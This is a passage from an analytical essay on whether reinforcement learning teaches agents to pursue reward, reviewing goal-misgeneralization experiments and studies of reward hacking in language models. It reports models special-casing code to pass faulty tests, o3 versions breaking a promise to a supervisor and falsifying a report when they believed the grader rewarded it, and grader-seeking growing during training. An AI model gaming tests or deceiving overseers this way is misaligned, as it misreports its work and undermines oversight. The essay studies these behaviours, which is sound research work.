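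The essay agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but it denies that reward only shapes an agent's dispositions. Its main argument is that an agent that never stops learning has to weigh what it already likes against the chance of finding something better, which requires a common scale.

For example, suppose an agent has ten visits to an ice cream shop left. The usual shop gives a reward of 5 per visit. A new one gives 10 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Staying with the usual shop is worth 50. Trying the new one and going back if it is bad is worth

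$$0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 45 = 61.5$$

so the agent should try it. With only one visit left, the new shop is worth 3 and the usual one 5, so it should not. An agent that makes this calculation is using reward to choose its actions.

This is a good objection to the claim in the forum version of Turner's essay that reward is never an optimization target in any sense, but it doesn't apply to every learner. The softmax agent tries different options only because each has some probability of being chosen, and it never compares the value of information with the value of a door.

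The distinction therefore preserves the separation claim but is inconsistent with part of the type claim, since on this view reward measures success while an agent is learning. The distinction doesn't predict which target states an agent will acquire. In the red-door example, swapping the feature sizes changed the agent's preference from red objects to doors, even though the success metric stayed the same.

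## Experiments on what trained systems pursue

In the red-door calculation, invented feature sizes determined whether the agent preferred red objects or doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real networks to play games using PPO, then changed the games and watched where the agents went. Their work first appeared more than a year before Turner's essay. They credit the 2019 paper and Mikulik with perhaps the earliest explicit statement of the distinction they test.

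### Coins, cheese and a yellow line

In the closest match to Mikulik's thought experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. After training, they replaced the line with two objects, a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. It had learned to follow colour more than shape, although both had predicted reward equally well in training.

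In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random instead, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it wasn't completely indifferent to it.

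Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that ignored the coin in this training would have lost at most about 2 percent of its reward, so a small difference in score was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins in training appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent went to coins wherever they were.

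The agent's reliance on location was harder to break in another maze, where it looked for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over increasingly large regions around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised them. One possible reason is that heading for the corner was still a good way to get near the cheese.

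Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was usually short of keys. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses this game. It treats a level with 3 keys and 10 chests as more or less useless for distinguishing the goal of opening chests from the goal of collecting keys, because an agent that also values keys will still open chests there. A level with 10 keys and 3 chests is useful because the same agent makes long detours for keys.

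### What these agents can establish

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is broken by comparing two explanations of its path. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was following a fixed policy without one. They call it goal misgeneralization when the agent gets little reward in the new setting but pursuing a goal explains its path better. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location was about 8 million times more likely under the goal explanation, while a path that got stuck was more than ten times as likely under the fixed-policy explanation. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the calculation checks the definition and not the trained networks, for which it would quickly become intractable.

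The definition doesn't require the agent to search internally, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". The work therefore supports the separation claim in the broad sense, in which a policy's goal is whatever best explains its behaviour, but doesn't show that any of these networks had a mesa-objective as the 2019 paper defines it.

Both accounts of training predict these results. On the 2019 account, "go right" and "get the coin" scored equally well, and the network's biases favoured the easier one. On Turner's account, each reward strengthened whatever had moved the agent to the right. The researchers varied the levels and compared the finished agents, but to choose between the accounts, they would have had to vary what the network was computing when it earned the same rewards.

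The researchers also examined the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates serve as the baseline for updates to the policy. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the policy walked through it and kept going in all 114 trials. The policy therefore wasn't pursuing the quantity that its training algorithm was estimating. This result is also consistent with selection reasoning, because no agent could pass the wall in training, so "go right" and "go to the wall" scored the same.

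The games provide almost no evidence about the improbability claim, because these networks had no way to tamper with the recorded reward and no text from which to learn that it was recorded.

### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

An experiment from August 2025 varied the computation more directly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether a model could learn to cheat from training examples in which it never cheats. TurnTrout is Turner, who suggested the idea.

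They gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, short programming problems along with tests for the finished code. One test in each problem was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. To pass them all, the model had to special-case its code, which means adding a rule that returns the wrong answer for that one input. Azarbal and colleagues counted this as a hack. Their procedure had three steps:

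1. They generated solutions with an instruction that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, because otherwise it wouldn't be rewarded. With this instruction, it hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions, choosing from ten attempts at each problem. A language model judged the code and the researchers checked it by hand, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
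3. They trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the hack rate fell. Training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter objected that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the instruction and so may have taught the model to cheat only when told to.

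The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. In one kept example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model pointed this out in its reasoning, discussed adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function. About half of the kept examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified a test as wrong. Most weren't suspicious, though. When the researchers read ten at random, they judged seven innocent and one borderline.

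Some numbers, invented except for the 28 percent, show how honest answers could teach a model to cheat. Suppose that with the instruction, the model thinks about special-casing in 60 percent of its attempts. It answers honestly 60 percent of the time when it has thought about it, and 90 percent of the time otherwise. It then hacks 28 percent of the time overall, and the share of honest answers that come with such thoughts is

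$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Suppose that without the instruction, the model reasons about special-casing 10 percent of the time and so hacks 13 percent of the time. If training on the honest answers makes it reason about special-casing 50 percent of the time and changes nothing else, the hack rate rises to 25 percent. Training also makes honest answers more likely, which lowers the hack rate, but in GPT-4o-mini the increase in reasoning about special-casing evidently had the larger effect.

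The same arithmetic would explain the results for other models. Azarbal and colleagues trained several of them on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In the calculation, a model that initially thinks about special-casing 90 percent of the time would do so 50 percent of the time after training, and its hack rate would fall from 37 to 25 percent. In every model, removing the instruction still led to more hacking than leaving it in.

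These transfers are also evidence against subliminal learning as the whole explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by a closely similar model, even when the text has no visible connection to the trait, so on its own it shouldn't have carried the effect over to other base models. But nobody ran the most informative control, which is to delete the reasoning and train on the code alone. One commenter guessed that most of the effect would disappear, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable.

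### How far this supports the mechanism claim

The same examples had opposite effects on the hack rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as we would expect from the mechanism claim if an update's effect depends on what the network already computes. Even when training used only correct answers, the result also depended on the reasoning behind them.

This is not clear evidence for Turner's account. The training was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce the whole text, including the reasoning. The labels were perfect for the code, but the training criterion also favoured models that wrote about tests. In the language of 2019, one could say that the base objective covered both the code and the writing about tests, and that the trained model did well on it.

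Ordinary reinforcement learning would also tend to have the opposite effect. If the model in the calculation had generated its solutions without the instruction, only about 7 percent of the honest ones would have involved thoughts of special-casing, compared with 10 percent of all its attempts, so rewarding the honest solutions would make those thoughts rarer. The increase depended on changing the instruction between generating the examples and training on them, and Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

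A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* noted that training on a written line of reasoning fairly clearly makes that reasoning more common, but that Turner's essay was about computations inside the network. An update moves the weights towards whatever makes the same words more likely, which might be a different computation from the one that produced them.

Turner nevertheless called the result "a win for the frame of 'reward reinforces previous computations.'" He said the frame had helped him predict that this line of research would succeed, though his prediction had been less specific than the eventual finding. Another commenter replied that in stories about deceptive AI from before 2022, training already reinforced deceptive reasoning. But in those stories the reasoning helps the model get reward, whereas here the model learned to think about special-casing even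 though those thoughts did not help it produce the honest answers. Someone else suggested, and this seems fair, that many people could have predicted the result once they knew the setup, and that Turner's way of thinking deserved credit mainly for suggesting the experiment.

### When reward-seeking spreads in a simulation

*Physics of RL* addresses the improbability claim with equations rather than a trained network. Its simulated model can attempt each task with or without reasoning about reward, and either approach can eventually reach a perfect score.

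With a single environment, reward-seeking came to dominate in two situations. In the first, reasoning about reward gave the model an initial advantage, and its direct skill at the task improved too slowly to remove it. In the second, there was no initial advantage, but the model got better at seeking reward so quickly that this approach overtook direct skill. Otherwise, direct skill could dominate, and longer training wouldn't necessarily change that, because direct skill could also reach a perfect score.

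Adding more environments of the same kind sped up learning, which could lead reward-seeking to dominate. When reasoning about reward had an initial advantage, the number of environments needed for this rose as reward-seeking's starting probability fell, roughly following a power law. For example, if a tenfold drop in starting probability doubled the number of environments needed, a hundredfold drop would quadruple it. The pattern also appeared when environments differed and similar ones shared more of what the model learned.

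If something like this is true of real training, the improbability claim can't be settled for all policies trained by reinforcement learning at once. It might hold for a robot that only learns to put trash away and fail for a language model trained on thousands of kinds of task. But the simulation provides no evidence about whether the claim holds for any real system, because its author chose the advantages and rates of transfer. The essay proposes measuring these quantities in language models, first on one environment at a time and then on several together.

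The simulation also defines reward-seekers more broadly than Turner's prediction does, including models that want reward only as a means to something else. The simulation's author said the equations don't specify whether such a model thinks of reward as what a grader wants, what will change the weights, or a number at some location in memory.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In a good test, pursuing reward and doing what people want should lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing models' beliefs. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour.

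They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. Another copy read the reverse. If the two copies then write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. The researchers measure this with the gap

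$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers double}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer double})$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, and logit turns that rate into the logarithm of its odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs the grader's preferences to conflict with users' because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may conclude that users prefer it too. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognize the statement as a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted.

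The researchers checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified whom each copy was trained to please, but on three of four sets of coding tasks it measured the user-pleasing copy as slightly favouring graders. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training, and the original model already leaned towards graders. Either way, changes in the gap over training are more informative than a single measurement.

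A further experiment tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as training went on. How much it favoured one of those other parties over another changed comparatively little. The growing preference for the grader was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some of the more complicated tasks.

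In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although completing the task meant breaking the promise. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set stated that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks completed at all costs.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
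|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87 percent condition. Its behavior changed mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

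### Has the improbability claim failed?

These results are stronger evidence against the improbability claim than anything in the games or the simulation, because sensitivity to the grader grew in a real system during ordinary reinforcement learning. This model also seems to have moved towards reward, which complicates the simple view that goals drift away from it.

But they don't refute Turner's prediction, which concerned models that value reward intrinsically and above all else. Højmark and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The deceptive agent of the 2019 paper, for example, would get a high reading on their measure.

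The tests also do not quite present the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which is between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. In the quotation-mark tests, the model can do the task either way. The late version's restraint when it believed the grader rewarded honesty comes closer, because it passed up a way of finishing the task. But the model might have had some attachment to honesty that the documents brought to mind. The early version also broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents.

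Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had already learned to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The corresponding shifts for Kimi K2.5 were 15 points for the version that had learned to cheat and 2 for the original. This suggests that training on cheating can produce a more general tendency to pursue graders' preferences, though the effect differed greatly between the two models. A model could instead learn only a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests.

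Researchers disagree about what reward hacking by recent reasoning models reveals about their values. High reward alone doesn't show what a model values, because a habit of satisfying tests, a wish for approval and a wish for a high recorded number can all produce the same code. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models, before any training on a set of simple grid games, scored well on the games' visible reward but poorly on their hidden safety objectives.

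### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A better test would hold rewards fixed during reinforcement learning and vary how the model reasons. Experimenters could briefly train two copies of one language model, so that one usually reasons about what the grader will reward and the other about what the user wants. They would adjust the copies until both solved the same share of tasks, then train both with the same tasks and rewards. The grader would check only the final answers and make no mistakes, so neither way of reasoning would get more reward.

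At intervals, the experimenters would apply the contrastive test and offer each copy Turner's choice between reward and task. They would need several runs with different random seeds. The runs would have to be long, because the copies would differ at the start whichever account of training is correct. A commenter on the perfect-labels experiment similarly proposed following it with ordinary reinforcement learning that always filtered out hacks, to see whether the hacking persisted.

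A second pair of runs could use a grader that makes predictable mistakes on, say, 2 percent of tasks. The two kinds of reasoning would then lead to different expectations:

| Way of predicting the result | Perfect grader | Grader with predictable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores, with a fixed bias towards simple policies | The copies become alike | Both come to reason about the grader |
| Follow the updates from each starting point | The copies stay different | The user-minded copy changes late, or never if it doesn't try the answers that the grader wrongly rewards |

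The perfect grader gives the sharper contrast. If the copies stayed different, that would count against treating training simply as a search for the best-scoring network, as the 2019 paper's equations do. It wouldn't show that the paper predicted the copies would become alike, and neither outcome would test the type claim. The experimenters would also have to specify any bias towards the starting weights in advance, since a selection account that can add one afterwards will fit either result.
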